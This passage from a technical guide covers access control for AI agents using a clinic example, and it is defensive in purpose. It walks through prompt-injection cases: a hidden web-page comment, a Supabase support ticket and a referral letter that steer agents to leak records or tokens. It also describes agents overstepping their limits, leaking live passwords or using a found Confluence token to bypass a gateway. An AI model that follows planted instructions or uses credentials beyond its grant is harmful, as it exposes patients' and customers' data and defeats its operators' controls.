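Revocation is also harder when copies of the lists exist in more than thirty places worldwide. Pang and colleagues describe one danger as the "new enemy" problem. Alice removes Bob from a document's list and then asks Charlie to add new material. If a server checks Bob's next request against an old copy of the list, Bob sees the new material. Zanzibar prevents this with a token that records the time of each change to the content. The service sends the token with later checks, and Zanzibar must then use a version of the lists at least that recent. But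 if the document hasn't changed since the removal, Zanzibar may still use a slightly older list that includes Bob, unless the service sends the token from the removal.

In a sample week in December 2018, Zanzibar held over 2 trillion statements, and the median time for most checks peaked at about 3 milliseconds. *What is Google Zanzibar?* describes OpenFGA as an open-source system with the same design. Cutler and colleagues found Cedar, their own product, about 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA on three example applications with randomly generated data. The difference might matter for a search that needs hundreds of checks, but it hardly matters for a single tool call, because the model takes far longer to respond.

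### AC4A: permissions on resources for agents

Sharma and Grossman built AC4A for an agent whose user wants to grant access to part of an application, such as two days of a calendar. Each application describes its resources as a tree. In a calendar, a year contains months and a month contains days, and permission for a year covers everything inside it. The application writes a particular resource as a path:

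`Year(2026)::Month(October)::Day(15)`

A question mark matches any value, so `Year(?)::Month(January)` means January in every year. A permission pairs such a path with an action. Each application defines its own actions, typically read, write and create. The permissions the user has granted form the agent's row of the access matrix.

The application also supplies two functions. The permission function takes a call and its arguments and returns the permissions the call needs. The other, `resource_difference(Need, Have)`, returns the part of `Need` that `Have` does not cover. If the agent needs access to 14 October and has access only to 15 October, the function returns 14 October. If the agent has access to all of October, nothing remains.

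When the agent makes a call, AC4A intercepts it and checks each action the call needs. It starts with all the resources the call needs for that action and goes through the action's granted permissions one at a time, each time keeping only what `resource_difference` returns. If anything remains after the last permission, AC4A refuses the whole call; otherwise, the action passes.

Suppose Rao's assistant is looking for a time for the follow-up and requests all calendar events on 14 and 15 October 2026. Rao has granted it read access to 15 October only.

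1. The permission function returns two needs, reading 14 October and reading 15 October.
2. AC4A takes the one granted permission, for 15 October, and subtracts it from each need. The need for 15 October disappears and the need for 14 October stays.
3. There are no more permissions to try, so AC4A refuses the call. The agent doesn't get the events for 15 October either, though it could ask for that day alone.
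4. The dashboard shows Rao what was missing: read access to 14 October. Rao grants it.
5. The agent repeats the call. The permission for 15 October removes one need, the permission for 14 October removes the other, and the call goes through.

Permission to create an event on 14 October would not have helped, because the loop for reading considers only read permissions.

The result depends on how precise the two functions are. An application may round the need up to all of October, which is safe but inconvenient. With a simple `resource_difference`, granting two single days would then never cover the need, so Rao would have to grant the entire month. Rounding down is dangerous because if the permission function returns only January for a call that reads up to mid-February, AC4A will check only January and still let the agent see the February data.

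`resource_difference` may also return too much, which leads to unnecessary refusals, but it must never subtract something that the user hasn't granted. In symbols, the requirement is

*Need* ∖ *Have* ⊆ *Remaining*.

Sharma and Grossman state a weaker condition, that the check stays sound as long as the function returns nothing outside the original need. This is not enough, because a function that always returned the empty set would meet the condition, and a user who had granted read access to a single day would have opened the whole calendar for reading.

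AC4A also works for agents that use a web browser. A configuration file links parts of a page to resources and actions. Before the agent sees the page, AC4A hides the parts the agent has no permission for. Any part the file doesn't mention stays visible, which is the opposite of refusing by default, so an incomplete file can expose data.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrate AC4A in two case studies, using GPT-5.4-mini. In a tic-tac-toe game, the agent could read the history of past games only after the user granted read permission, and delete one only after the user also granted write permission. In the second, the agent used an Outlook calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet to book a flight. With read access to June 2026, it could see June but not July, and it couldn't add an event on 29 June. It could search for flights but not book one until the user granted permission for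 that flight, and AC4A then blocked it from reading the credit card. The researchers deliberately triggered many of the forbidden requests, so the case studies show that the mechanism can work with real applications, but they don't measure its error rate or how often users would grant too much.

Sharma and Grossman say the biggest practical limitation is that somebody has to write the permission functions and page configurations and keep them up to date. Their calendar example shows the risk. It chooses the action by looking for words such as "create" or "update" in the operation's name and otherwise assumes the operation only reads. An operation called `delete_event` would therefore need only read permission.

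AC4A can't directly express a condition such as "purchases under $200". A user who grants October and later grants the whole year must remove both permissions to withdraw access to October. Permissions last until the user removes them, so an agent given write access to a date so it can change one appointment could later delete another on that date. The system can also leak information indirectly. For example, an event marked "weekly" reveals something about next week, even if the agent is only allowed to see this week's events.

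### Searches and lists

Unlike the requests so far, a search may not name a resource. If Rao asks the assistant which patients are due for a blood test, the model may call `search_records` with a few words and no record number. Permission to search doesn't determine which results Rao may see, so before any results reach the model, the service has to check each one or search only the records that Rao may read. Pang and colleagues mention that a single search can require tens to hundreds of checks.

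The same problem arises in retrieval-augmented generation, where a program searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the model's text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an insurance officer who may see claim 4471, which is in her queue, but not claim 4472. It compares three ways to keep the second claim from her:

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
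|---|---|---|
| Separate collections | Restricted documents are in a store of their own | Duplication, and many combinations to maintain |
| Labels on passages | The search considers only passages whose labels match the user | A change of policy means relabelling every passage |
| Filtering afterwards | The search returns everything, and a program drops what the user may not see | The store has already released the passage, so one faulty filter exposes it |

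According to the book, filtering results after the search is not enough by itself for regulated data, and its example uses this only as a second layer behind labels. Filtering afterwards can also leave out permitted passages. If the search returns its ten best passages and the filter removes eight, Rao gets only two, even though there may be more permitted passages further down. And if the assistant reports that ten records matched, it reveals that eight records Rao isn't permitted to see matched the search.

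The labels also have to be right. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that some defences remain vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the documents' labels are wrong. In another case, a filter for confidential company material caught only about 74% of what it should have when users didn't mention a project by name. *ARBITER* (2025) uses AI to filter documents by the user's role and reaches 85% accuracy on made-up roles, which the paper describes as not yet good enough for deployment. If the clinic already has an access control list for each record, it doesn't need to infer who may see that record.

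Some searches follow links from one document to the next. If p-17 mentions a brother whose record is p-19, a program that checks permission only for the first document could also retrieve p-19, even if the user isn't allowed to see it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that checks authorization again at every link. Even a permitted document may contain parts that the user shouldn't see. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a mechanism that removes those parts, such as personal details, before the text reaches the model.

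Agents that write their own database queries make this harder, because the clinic can't predict which records a query will read or change. Many databases offer row-level security. An administrator attaches a condition to the records table, for example that the current user must be on the patient's treating team, and the database applies it to every query on that table. If the patients in p-17, p-18 and p-19 all have diabetes and Rao is on the team for only the first two, a search for diabetes returns two rows, and a query that counts the patients returns 2. In the PostgreSQL database, turning on row-level security without any condition hides every row from ordinary users.

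How well these conditions protect records depends on the account that the harness uses to connect. In PostgreSQL, administrators with full rights bypass the conditions, and the table's owner normally does too, so an assistant that connects through either account can read every row in the table. Many applications share one database account among all their users and store the real user's name in a session setting, which the condition checks. That works when programmers write all the queries, but a model that can write any query can also change the setting from Rao to Lind. The clinic can prevent this by having the harness log in with a database account that belongs to Rao alone and basing the condition on that account's name.

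## Where in the system must the check be made?

A request may pass through several programs between the model's tool call and patient record p-19, and the clinic can put a check in any of them. So far the harness has sent its requests straight to the records service. In a larger organisation, it often sends them to a gateway, a program that receives calls for many tools and forwards each one to the right tool server. The tool server contains the code behind a tool such as `read_record` and sends its own request to the backend, here the records service and its database.

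Any place where a program can allow or refuse a request is an enforcement point. The four programs compare roughly as follows:

| Enforcement point | What it can see | What it usually can't see | How a request can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Rao's request, the conversation, the tool name and the arguments | The record and its access control list | Another program with a credential calls the gateway, tool server or backend |
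| Gateway | The tool name, the arguments and the caller's identity | The conversation and the record | A program calls the tool server or backend directly |
| Tool server | The arguments of its own tools and the identity in the token | The conversation and calls to other tools | A program calls the backend directly or through another tool |
| Backend | The record, its access control list and the identity in the credential | What Rao asked for and what the agent has read | Someone opens a copy of the record, or connects to the database behind the service |

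Surapani and colleagues compare six placements, five of which fit these four programs. The other is a sandbox, which limits the files, network connections and programs that a process on one machine can use. They write that a check close to the data is better able to stop a request than one close to the model, but has less information about the task. For example, the harness has Rao's request, which was only about p-17, so it could refuse a call for p-18. The records service would allow that call, because Rao may read p-18.

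### Deciding and enforcing

A check has two parts, which can run in different programs. A decision point applies the policy to allow or deny a request, and an enforcement point holds the request until it receives the decision, then carries it out. Cedar's engine, for example, only makes the decision, and the application that calls it has to enforce it. The clinic could keep all the rules in one place by running one decision service for its records, calendar and billing systems. Each system would still need its own enforcement point, which should refuse requests whenever the decision service doesn't respond.

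A correct decision is useless if the request goes ahead without it, or if the enforcement point sends the wrong query to the decision service. If Rao requests p-19 but the records service checks whether Dr Lind may read it, the decision service will correctly return yes, and Rao will get the record.

### What the harness checks by default

Developers often put their access rules in the instructions the model reads. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of such instruction files in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness. It also cites Mellafe Zuvic's audit of three agent toolkits as evidence that the default settings lag behind research on access control.

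None of the three toolkits checks the values in a call by default, but each handles the call in its own way:

- LangChain looks up the tool's name in a table, generally checks that the arguments have the right shape, and runs the tool. A developer can attach functions that observe each call, but LangChain doesn't treat their answer as a veto. Such a function could recognise a bad payment and log it while the payment goes through.
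- LlamaIndex checks that a tool with that name exists and runs it with the model's arguments. If there is no such tool, it tells the model so and doesn't treat the call as a security event.
- The Stripe Agent Toolkit lets a developer choose which actions to offer and restrict the key that the toolkit uses. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, customer or price the model wrote. Stripe's own servers may check more, but the audit didn't cover them.

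Mellafe Zuvic also wrote ScopeGate, which checks the values in a call. It rejects a call unless the operator's policy lists the tool, every restricted argument has a permitted value, and any amount of money is within a limit. Some calls that change things must also carry a key that helps prevent the same action from running twice. If ScopeGate hits an error, it rejects the call. ScopeGate blocked the change of payout account described earlier because the attacker's account wasn't on the merchant's list.

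None of 48 hand-written attempts to get past the checker succeeded, including some with invisible characters or lookalike letters. Mellafe Zuvic then had a language model, GLM-5.2, attack the checker for 40 rounds and gave it the reason for each refusal. All 29 of its unauthorised attempts failed. Ten legitimate tasks went through without a wrongful refusal. These are small tests by the person who wrote the checker, so they show that it works as designed but not that nobody can get past it.

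The tests found a hole in an early version of the checker, which refused a payment if the amount was greater than the limit. Any size comparison with the special numeric value NaN ("not a number") is false, so the checker let a payment of NaN through. The repaired version allows a payment only if the amount is an ordinary number between zero and the limit. Developers should generally write checks this way, so that a value nobody thought of leads to a refusal.

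ScopeGate's policy has to come from people or systems that the model can't influence. If the model had helped compile the list of permitted accounts, a planted sentence could have led it to add the attacker's account before the payment. ScopeGate can run in the harness, in a separate program on the same machine or in a gateway, but it checks only the calls that pass through it.

### A gateway in front of thousands of tools

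*Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that Alibaba Cloud has run in production for eight months in five cloud regions. Agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, which puts the tool's name and arguments in the body of the request. Ordinary web gateways route requests by their address and headers, so they can't distinguish `read_record` from `delete_record`. Alibaba's gateway also reads the body.

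Applied to Rao's request, its access control would work like this:

1. The gateway authenticates the client with a key or token and establishes that the user is Rao.
2. When the agent asks for a list of tools or searches for one, the gateway returns only the tools that Rao may use.
3. When the agent calls a tool, the gateway checks that Rao may call it.
4. The gateway attaches the credential that the backend expects and forwards the call.

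Checking at step 3 is necessary because hiding a tool from the list doesn't stop an agent from calling it by name.

The policy connects people to tools, so this gateway could let Rao use `read_record` and withhold `delete_record`, but it wouldn't distinguish p-17 from p-19. If the credential in step 4 belonged to one account shared by all the clinic's staff, the records service couldn't identify Rao as the caller or apply Rao's permissions, and the gateway would be a confused deputy for everyone who uses it. The gateway should therefore forward a credential that identifies Rao.

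Some backends have no authentication, so the gateway makes the only check. Li and colleagues have the gateway forward requests to these backends over a protected connection. This is a reasonable way to protect an old system that is hard to change, but it fails if another program can connect to the backend directly.

The gateway adds little delay compared with the model's own work. Its mean response time was about 2.8 milliseconds without session tracking, while an agent in the same evaluation took 6.2 seconds on average to choose a tool from a short list. With session tracking, a single copy of the gateway took 4.6 milliseconds at about 100 requests per second, including 3.5 for the tracking itself. With four copies, the mean rose to 16.3 milliseconds and the slowest 1% of requests took more than 55, mostly because a copy often had to fetch session data from a shared store. Li and colleagues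 give no separate time for the permission check, so these figures are better evidence about session tracking than about access control.

### Taking the user's identity from the token

Tool servers are prone to a coding error that makes a check worthless. The security company Quarkslab built a deliberately weak medical assistant to demonstrate it. The assistant had a tool, `get_patient_medical_history`, that took a patient number from the model and returned that patient's history. A user logged in as patient 1 asked for another patient's history and got it.

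Quarkslab then added a line to the system prompt telling the model to access only the logged-in patient's records, and the same request failed. But when the user gave the assistant a web page about a diabetes study, with a request for everything about patient 2 hidden in a comment, the assistant returned patient 2's data. The model was Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024. Current models would probably ignore the hidden request more often, but the tool would still return any record the model requested.

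Quarkslab fixed the tool by comparing the requested patient number with the logged-in user's number, which the server stores outside the model's reach. The hidden comment then failed even with the original prompt. A shorter version of the tool takes no patient number and always returns the logged-in user's history.

Removing the argument works for a patient with one record, but Rao has many patients, so the model has to say which record it wants. It shouldn't also say who is asking. Here are two versions of the clinic's handler, the code that runs when a call to `read_record` arrives:

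```
# Version A: takes the user from the arguments
read_record(args, token):
    verify(token)
    user   = args.user_id
    record = args.record_id
    if not allowed(user, "read", record):
        refuse
    return fetch(record)

# Version B: takes the user from the verified token
read_record(args, token):
    claims = verify(token)
    user   = claims.subject
    record = args.record_id
    if not allowed(user, "read", record):
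        refuse
    return fetch(record)
```

The flaw in version A is easy to miss in a code review because the handler verifies the token and checks the permission. Suppose the referral letter in p-17 contains an instruction to call `read_record` with the user `lind` and the record `p-19`, and the assistant follows it. Rao's token is genuine, so `verify` succeeds. The handler then checks whether Lind, rather than Rao, may read p-19. Lind may, so the handler returns the record to Rao's assistant.

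Version B ignores any user name in the arguments. The token identifies Rao, `allowed` returns no for p-19, and the handler rejects the request. This depends on `verify` correctly checking the token, including who issued it and for which service.

The same error occurs with tenants, the separate customers of a shared system. If several clinics use one records service and its tool accepts a `clinic_id` from the model, a planted sentence could direct the assistant to another clinic's patients. The service should take the clinic from the token instead. If Rao works at two clinics, the model may need to choose between them, but the service must confirm that Rao belongs to the clinic the model chose.

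### Why the backend has to check as well

The records service still needs its own check even if the clinic has a careful harness, a gateway and a tool server that uses version B. The clinic's billing software, laboratory system and nightly reports probably use the records service too, and they don't go through the agent's gateway. Without a check in the records service, each of these programs would need its own correct copy of the rules, and one forgotten copy could expose p-19. And if the records service trusted any request that carried the tool server's credential, an attacker who stole that credential could skip every earlier check.

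A check protects a resource only if every route to the resource passes through it. A check in the records service meets this condition if that service is the only program that can open the database. If the nightly report connects to the database directly, the clinic must either put the check in the database or make the report go through the records service.

Earlier enforcement points also receive only a description of the record. The assistant might request a patient's record by number, name or next appointment. The harness can compare that text with a list, but the records service finds the record and its access control list. If two patients share a name, a harness rule that permits the name could allow a request for the wrong patient's record.

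Even a check in the database doesn't cover copies. A backup, an exported spreadsheet or a search index may contain the text of p-19 without its access control list, so the clinic has to protect each copy as a separate resource.

### What the earlier checks add

The backend's check is necessary, but it can't detect some attacks. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but not the restriction that the task is read-only. The finance agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential, and the payment goes through.

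Whether a check stops this payment depends on where it is and what information reaches it:

- A harness that keeps the original limit for both agents would refuse, because a payment isn't part of summarising invoices. A harness that checks the finance agent only against its own list of tools would allow it.
- A gateway would refuse if the token carried the read-only limit. Otherwise it would see a finance agent making a payment, which is what finance agents do.
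- The payment service would see a valid credential with permission to pay. It could refuse because the recipient was unknown or the amount too high, but it has no way to know that the user had asked only for a summary.

The backend can therefore apply the limits of the task only if they travel with the request, for example inside the credential.

An earlier check, made in the harness, can also compare several actions. If an agent reads a confidential file and then emails a stranger, the file service and the mail service each receive only one request, and each request is permitted on its own. The harness handles both requests and could refuse the email.

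Shah and Kathrotia tested how much a harness can detect from its own records. They created 240 runs, half of them with a planted fault. In one kind of fault, a user approved an action once, the harness returned to an earlier point in the task, and the agent used the same approval again. Both requests could look valid to a backend, but a harness that counts how often each approval is used can refuse the second. With a log of tool calls alone, the harness detected 16.7% of the faulty runs. With a log that also recorded approvals, the sources of text and changes to the agent's memory, it detected 98.3%, with no false alarms. Recording an action typically took about 22 microseconds. Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the records, so the detection rate would probably be lower for faults nobody had anticipated. They also assume that an attacker can't modify the harness, and they leave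 open the problem of actions that bypass its log.

### When the agent finds another route

An agent can bypass a check without attacking it if it finds a credential for another route. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it collected all the variables stored on the computer and leaked live passwords.

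Suppose a company wants to stop its coding agent from reading Confluence, which holds its internal wiki, so it removes the Confluence tool from its gateway. The developer's computer still holds a Confluence API token, a key that lets programs use the wiki on the developer's behalf. An agent with a command line could find this token and send a request straight to Confluence. The request would bypass the gateway, and Confluence would still accept it because the company hasn't changed who may read the wiki.

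Confluence would still check the request, but the token identifies the developer, so Confluence would return any page the developer may read. The company could keep the token where the agent can't read it, or use a sandbox to block the agent's direct connection to Confluence. If the company wants Confluence itself to refuse the request, it has to give the agent its own identity and make sure the agent can't use the developer's.

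## Whose permissions apply when an agent acts for a user?

When the clinic's assistant requests a patient record, the records service looks up the assistant, Rao or both in the access control list, depending on which credential the harness sends. That credential also affects what an investigator can later learn from the log.

### A service account, the user's identity, or both

A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. If the assistant uses one, the records service checks only what the assistant may do. The account has to cover every doctor's patients, so the assistant becomes a confused deputy that Rao can use to open p-19. The log shows that the assistant opened the record, but not for whom. Surapani and colleagues warn about "shadow agents", which staff set up without registering them. If these agents use a shared key, nobody can trace their actions to a person.

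A service account is the right choice for work that no user requested. For example, a nightly job that counts the next day's appointments acts for the clinic, so no user's permissions apply.

With impersonation, the assistant presents a credential that identifies it as Rao. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an internet standard, explains that the service can't distinguish the impersonator from the real user. The service refuses the assistant's request to read p-19 because Rao isn't allowed to read it. The credential can be limited to certain operations, a short time or a single use, but within those limits the assistant can do whatever Rao can. If the assistant writes a wrong dose into p-17, the log attributes the entry to Rao.

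The third arrangement is on-behalf-of access, which Jones and colleagues call delegation. The assistant has its own identity, and the credential names both the assistant and Rao. The records service can check and log both. The clinic can also disable the assistant without locking Rao out.

Suppose the clinic lets the assistant read every patient record but write to none. Without any further limits, the arrangements would compare like this:

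| Arrangement | Write p-17 | Read p-19 | Log entry after reading p-17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service account | Refuse | Allow | assistant read p-17 |
| Impersonation | Allow | Refuse | rao read p-17 |
| On behalf of Rao | Refuse | Refuse | assistant, for rao, read p-17 |

An agent's own permissions can expand after it is approved. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent approved to read a calendar may later gain a tool for email or payments without any change to its code. They recommend a new approval whenever an agent's tools change.

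### The intersection rule

On-behalf-of access still lets the assistant read p-18, which Rao may read but which has nothing to do with the request. A session policy, a limit attached to a credential for one task, can exclude it. Let *U* be the set of actions that the user may perform, each paired with a resource. Let *A* be the same for the agent and *S* the set that the session policy permits. The agent's effective rights are

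*E* = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *S*.

Rao may read and write p-17 and read p-18. The assistant may only read records, and the session policy covers only p-17. On patient records, this leaves a single permission:

| Request | Rao may | Assistant may | Session policy permits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read p-17 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Write p-17 | Yes | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Read p-18 | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |
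| Read p-19 | No | Yes | No | Refuse |

The calendar service applies the same rule to the follow-up appointment, using its own permissions.

Suppose the referral letter contains a hidden instruction to fetch p-18 and then p-19, and the assistant tries to follow it. Only the session policy stops the request for p-18, because Rao and the assistant may both read that record. The request for p-19 would fail even without a session policy, because Rao has no access to that record.

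The rule also prevents the confused deputy as *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* defines it, where an access succeeds because the agent has permission even though the user doesn't, since every action in *E* is also in *U*. But the rule doesn't depend on who wanted the action. If the letter contains a request for something in *E*, such as reading p-17 again, the service will allow it.

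To implement the rule, the service has to run the lookup once for Rao and once for the assistant, and require both to succeed. A developer could easily make the mistake of adding the assistant to the list of Rao's groups instead. A permission for either one would then be enough, so the service would compute *U* ∪ *A* and Rao would get p-19 through the assistant's permissions.

Sometimes a program legitimately needs to do something its user can't. With this rule, Hardy's compiler couldn't have overwritten the billing file, but it probably couldn't have recorded its statistics either, since users had no legitimate reason to write to the statistics file. The clinic has a similar problem if Rao isn't allowed to read Dr Lind's calendar but wants an appointment when both are free. It could provide a tool that reads both calendars under a service account and returns only the free times. The tool's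 code, rather than the model, then determines how much Rao learns about Lind's day.

### The Supabase demonstration

In 2025, researchers at General Analysis showed that an agent using a service-level key can leak private data to a customer (Willison, 2025, *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*). In their scenario, a developer keeps an application's data with Supabase, a database company, and asks the coding assistant Cursor to list the latest support tickets. Cursor connects with a key that bypasses row-level security, the database's rules about who may see which rows. One ticket, written by a customer, contains instructions for the assistant. Cursor follows them by reading a private table of access tokens and copying its contents into the ticket, where the customer can read them.

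The customer had no access to the token table, but the developer presumably did, so checking the developer's permissions as well would not have prevented the leak. Listing tickets requires only read access to the tickets table. A session policy limited to that access would have stopped the assistant from reading the token table and from writing the reply. Willison notes that Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only mode. That mode would have stopped the assistant from sending the tokens back to the attacker, but not from reading them.

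In its reply, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), Supabase accepts that connecting an agent to live data without further safeguards can leak that data. It disputes that the connection "bypasses" row-level security, which it says is fully enforced, but adds that the connection may run with higher privilege, as it did here. The rules were in place but didn't restrict the key the agent was using. Supabase also says no customer had reported a leak by this route.

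Supabase had tried wrapping query results in warnings against following any instructions inside them, which reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. The company now advises developers to use test data and never connect agents directly to production data. This is sound advice for someone building an application, but it doesn't help the clinic, whose assistant needs real records. Supabase also planned access tokens with limits on tools and data, and a connection that would use the permissions developers had already set. These plans would address the key itself by limiting what the agent can access.

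### How a token can name both the user and the agent

For the intersection rule to work, the records service needs reliable evidence of who Rao and the assistant are. OAuth, a family of protocols through which a user can let one program use another service, has a standard way to provide it. This is token exchange, also known as RFC 8693, in which a program trades one token for another. At the clinic it could work like this:

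1. Rao logs in, and the harness receives a token that identifies Rao.
2. The harness sends this token to the authorization server as the `subject_token`. It adds an `actor_token` that identifies the assistant, and asks for a token to read records at the records service.
3. The authorization server validates both tokens and decides whether this assistant may act for Rao. Rao's token can carry a claim for this purpose, `may_act`, which names a party allowed to do so.
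4. The authorization server issues a new token for the records service.
5. The harness attaches the new token to the tool call.

The new token could contain these claims:

```
{
  "iss":   "clinic-authorization-server",
  "aud":   "records-service",
  "sub":   "rao",
  "act":   { "sub": "assistant" },
  "scope": "records:read",
  "exp":   1791367500
}
```

`sub` identifies the subject, the person for whom the request is made, and `act` identifies the actor, the party making it. `exp` is the token's expiry time. If the harness sends only Rao's token in step 2, without an `actor_token`, the result is impersonation. Even if it sends both tokens, the authorization server's policy determines whether the new token names both parties.

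The harness should also have to authenticate itself before it exchanges a token. Jones and colleagues warn that otherwise anyone who steals a token can exchange it for other tokens.

A single token request that covers several services can ask for more access than the assistant needs. Suppose the assistant needs to read a record and create an appointment. If the harness requests one token with the scopes `read` and `create` for both the records service and the calendar service, it also requests the right to create records and read the calendar. The harness can avoid this by requesting a separate token for each service, with only the scope needed there.

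The standard leaves several things to the clinic. It defines how to name Rao and the assistant but doesn't require the service to intersect their permissions. The scope `records:read` doesn't identify p-17, so the token needs another place for the session policy. Surapani and colleagues mention Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that adds structured details about a particular transaction. Those details could include a record number. The exchange doesn't link the two tokens, so if the authorization server cancels Rao's original token, the new one normally remains valid until it expires, unless the clinic has built a way to pass the cancellation on.

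### Chains of agents

An agent may give part of its task to another agent. Suppose the assistant asks a second agent, the summariser, to read p-17 and write the summary. At each such step, the rights should stay the same or shrink. If *R*₁ is what the assistant may do for this task, the summariser should get

*R*₂ = *R*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ *S*₂,

where *A*₂ is the set of the summariser's own permissions and *S*₂ is what its part of the task needs. A third agent would start from *R*₂, and so on. No agent in the chain can then do anything that Rao couldn't do, and a hijacked summariser can't book appointments because the assistant never gave it that right.

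An agent may fail to pass on a restriction, as in the earlier invoice example, or the last agent may use a credential that identifies the program but not the user. Surapani and colleagues use the term "authority drift" for the result, in which a request reaches a service with authority that is broader, longer-lasting or harder to trace than what the user granted.

Token exchange can record the chain by putting one `act` claim inside another:

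```
"sub": "rao",
"act": { "sub": "summariser",
         "act": { "sub": "assistant" } }
```

The outermost actor is the current one, here the summariser. According to Jones and colleagues, a service must base its decision only on the token's main claims and the current actor, and earlier actors are included only for information.

As a result, a chain of agents can gain a right that an earlier agent lacked. The assistant may only read records, but suppose the summariser may also write to them for another task. Rao may write to p-17, so a service that checked only Rao's and the summariser's permissions would allow the write, even though the assistant has no right to make it. To prevent this, the authorization server must carry the limit forward each time it issues a token, for example by never adding a scope that the previous token lacked. The standard suggests scopes and short lifetimes to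 guard against abuse, but doesn't require each new token to be narrower than the last.

Surapani and colleagues point to another kind of token, the macaroon, which carries its own restrictions, such as limits on which record it can access, when it expires or how many times it can be used. A holder can add restrictions before passing the token on but can't remove any. The service must understand each restriction to enforce it.

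Subramanian and Sengupta give an example in which agents delegate permissions to one another to book a holiday. The user gives a coordinating agent a budget of $5,000, and the coordinator gives a flight agent $1,500 and permission to reserve seats. None of the agents may pay until the user has approved the whole plan. The coordinator then revokes their tokens and issues new ones that permit payment. The airline can check the chain of delegation and refuse the request if any limit increased from one agent to the next. The user can also stop the whole process by revoking the coordinator's token, as long as the services check for revocation.

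They acknowledge that what counts as narrower depends on the subject. Comparing two budgets is easy, but comparing two descriptions of a task's purpose may not be. Checking each step also can't enforce a total budget. If the coordinator gave four agents $1,500 each, every token would be within the $5,000 limit, but together the agents could spend $6,000, so somebody has to keep a running total.

### A gap analysis of multi-agent systems

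*Delegation Without Trust*, dated 31 August 2026, examines how far existing software and standards provide this. It assumes that an attacker controls everything the model writes. A system passes only if the agent still can't exceed the rights delegated to it, a stolen credential doesn't work from another program, and the log shows who was responsible.

The analysis considers four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains permissions through prompt injection, and a compromised sub-agent with too much access. It derives eight requirements from these threats and rates nine standards and token formats against those requirements. Biscuit, one of the nine, is a token format similar to macaroons. SPIFFE gives running programs their own identities, and mutual TLS and DPoP tie a token to a secret key that the token's holder must prove it has.

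| Requirement | Rated as fully meeting it |
|---|---|
| Each agent's authority traces back to a person's grant | Token exchange, macaroons, Biscuit |
| Delegation can only narrow rights | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| A stolen token is useless to another program | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP |
| Credentials are short-lived | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, SPIFFE, Model Context Protocol |
| Keys and secrets change automatically | SPIFFE |
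| Revocation takes effect promptly at every enforcement point | None |
| The log is complete and reveals tampering | None |
| The decision is made outside the model | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit |

No standard meets all eight requirements, and the paper finds no standard profile that combines the parts needed for one agent to delegate to another. These ratings are interpretations of the specifications and are not always consistent. One table gives the Model Context Protocol partial credit for revocation and none for the log, while another does the reverse.

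The paper also examines three toolkits for building agents: LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. None of them meets any of the requirements by default. The evidence is strongest for LangGraph, where the researchers ran a scripted agent and saw its forbidden calls go through. For the other two, they only inspected the code. Mellafe Zuvic's independent audit came to a similar conclusion about LangGraph. The toolkits don't claim to be authorization systems, so developers have to meet the requirements themselves.

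To fill this gap, the researchers built a broker, a program that sits between agents and tools. Each agent proves its identity to the broker. When an agent delegates a task, the broker issues a new short-lived token that grants fewer permissions than the old one and works only for the receiving agent. The broker checks every tool call against the token and logs the chain of delegation. Revoking a token also disables the tokens derived from it.

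In tests, the broker blocked all four threats, while a comparison system with one broad token and no outside checks blocked none. The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its own design and accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 of 8,100 actions, compared with all 8,100 in the comparison system. A check took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop. As the researchers expected, one attack succeeded, in which an attacker who could pose as a token's rightful holder used a stolen token.

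The difference between 1.5 and 8,100 is less impressive than it looks, because one system gave the sub-agent access to everything and the other gave it only the access its task required. In a real clinic, the figure would depend on how narrowly each task was defined. The study didn't measure that, and it didn't use a live model. The broker also checks only whether an action is within the grant, so it stops a confused deputy only when the attacker wants something outside that grant.

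Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product called LLM Shield. The paper presents the product as a practical version of the same principles, but all the test results come from the separate broker, so they provide little evidence of how well LLM Shield works. The company hasn't released the broker's code, so outsiders can't rerun the tests. The argument that delegation should only narrow rights doesn't depend on the product, and Surapani and colleagues also make that argument.

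### Where the standards stand

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published the token exchange standard, has received several proposals for agents. Most are Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after six months and are not standards. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that the `act` claim is a useful building block, but that OAuth has no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token or to indicate what type of entity an actor is. This individual draft from April 2026 is meant to provide a consistent way to do both. Surapani and colleagues describe another draft, AI Agent Authentication and Authorization, which treats agents as running programs with delegated authority and emphasises that information about the user must be preserved at each step. Subramanian and Sengupta list further drafts on names for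 agents, a registry of their identities and an OAuth profile for their permissions.

The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises responses to a request for information from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It lists the OpenID Foundation, which is responsible for the login standard OpenID Connect, among the organisations that support separate identities for agents, with their own verifiable credentials, limited permissions and fast revocation. It also reports a consensus that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are a good basis but incomplete for agents.

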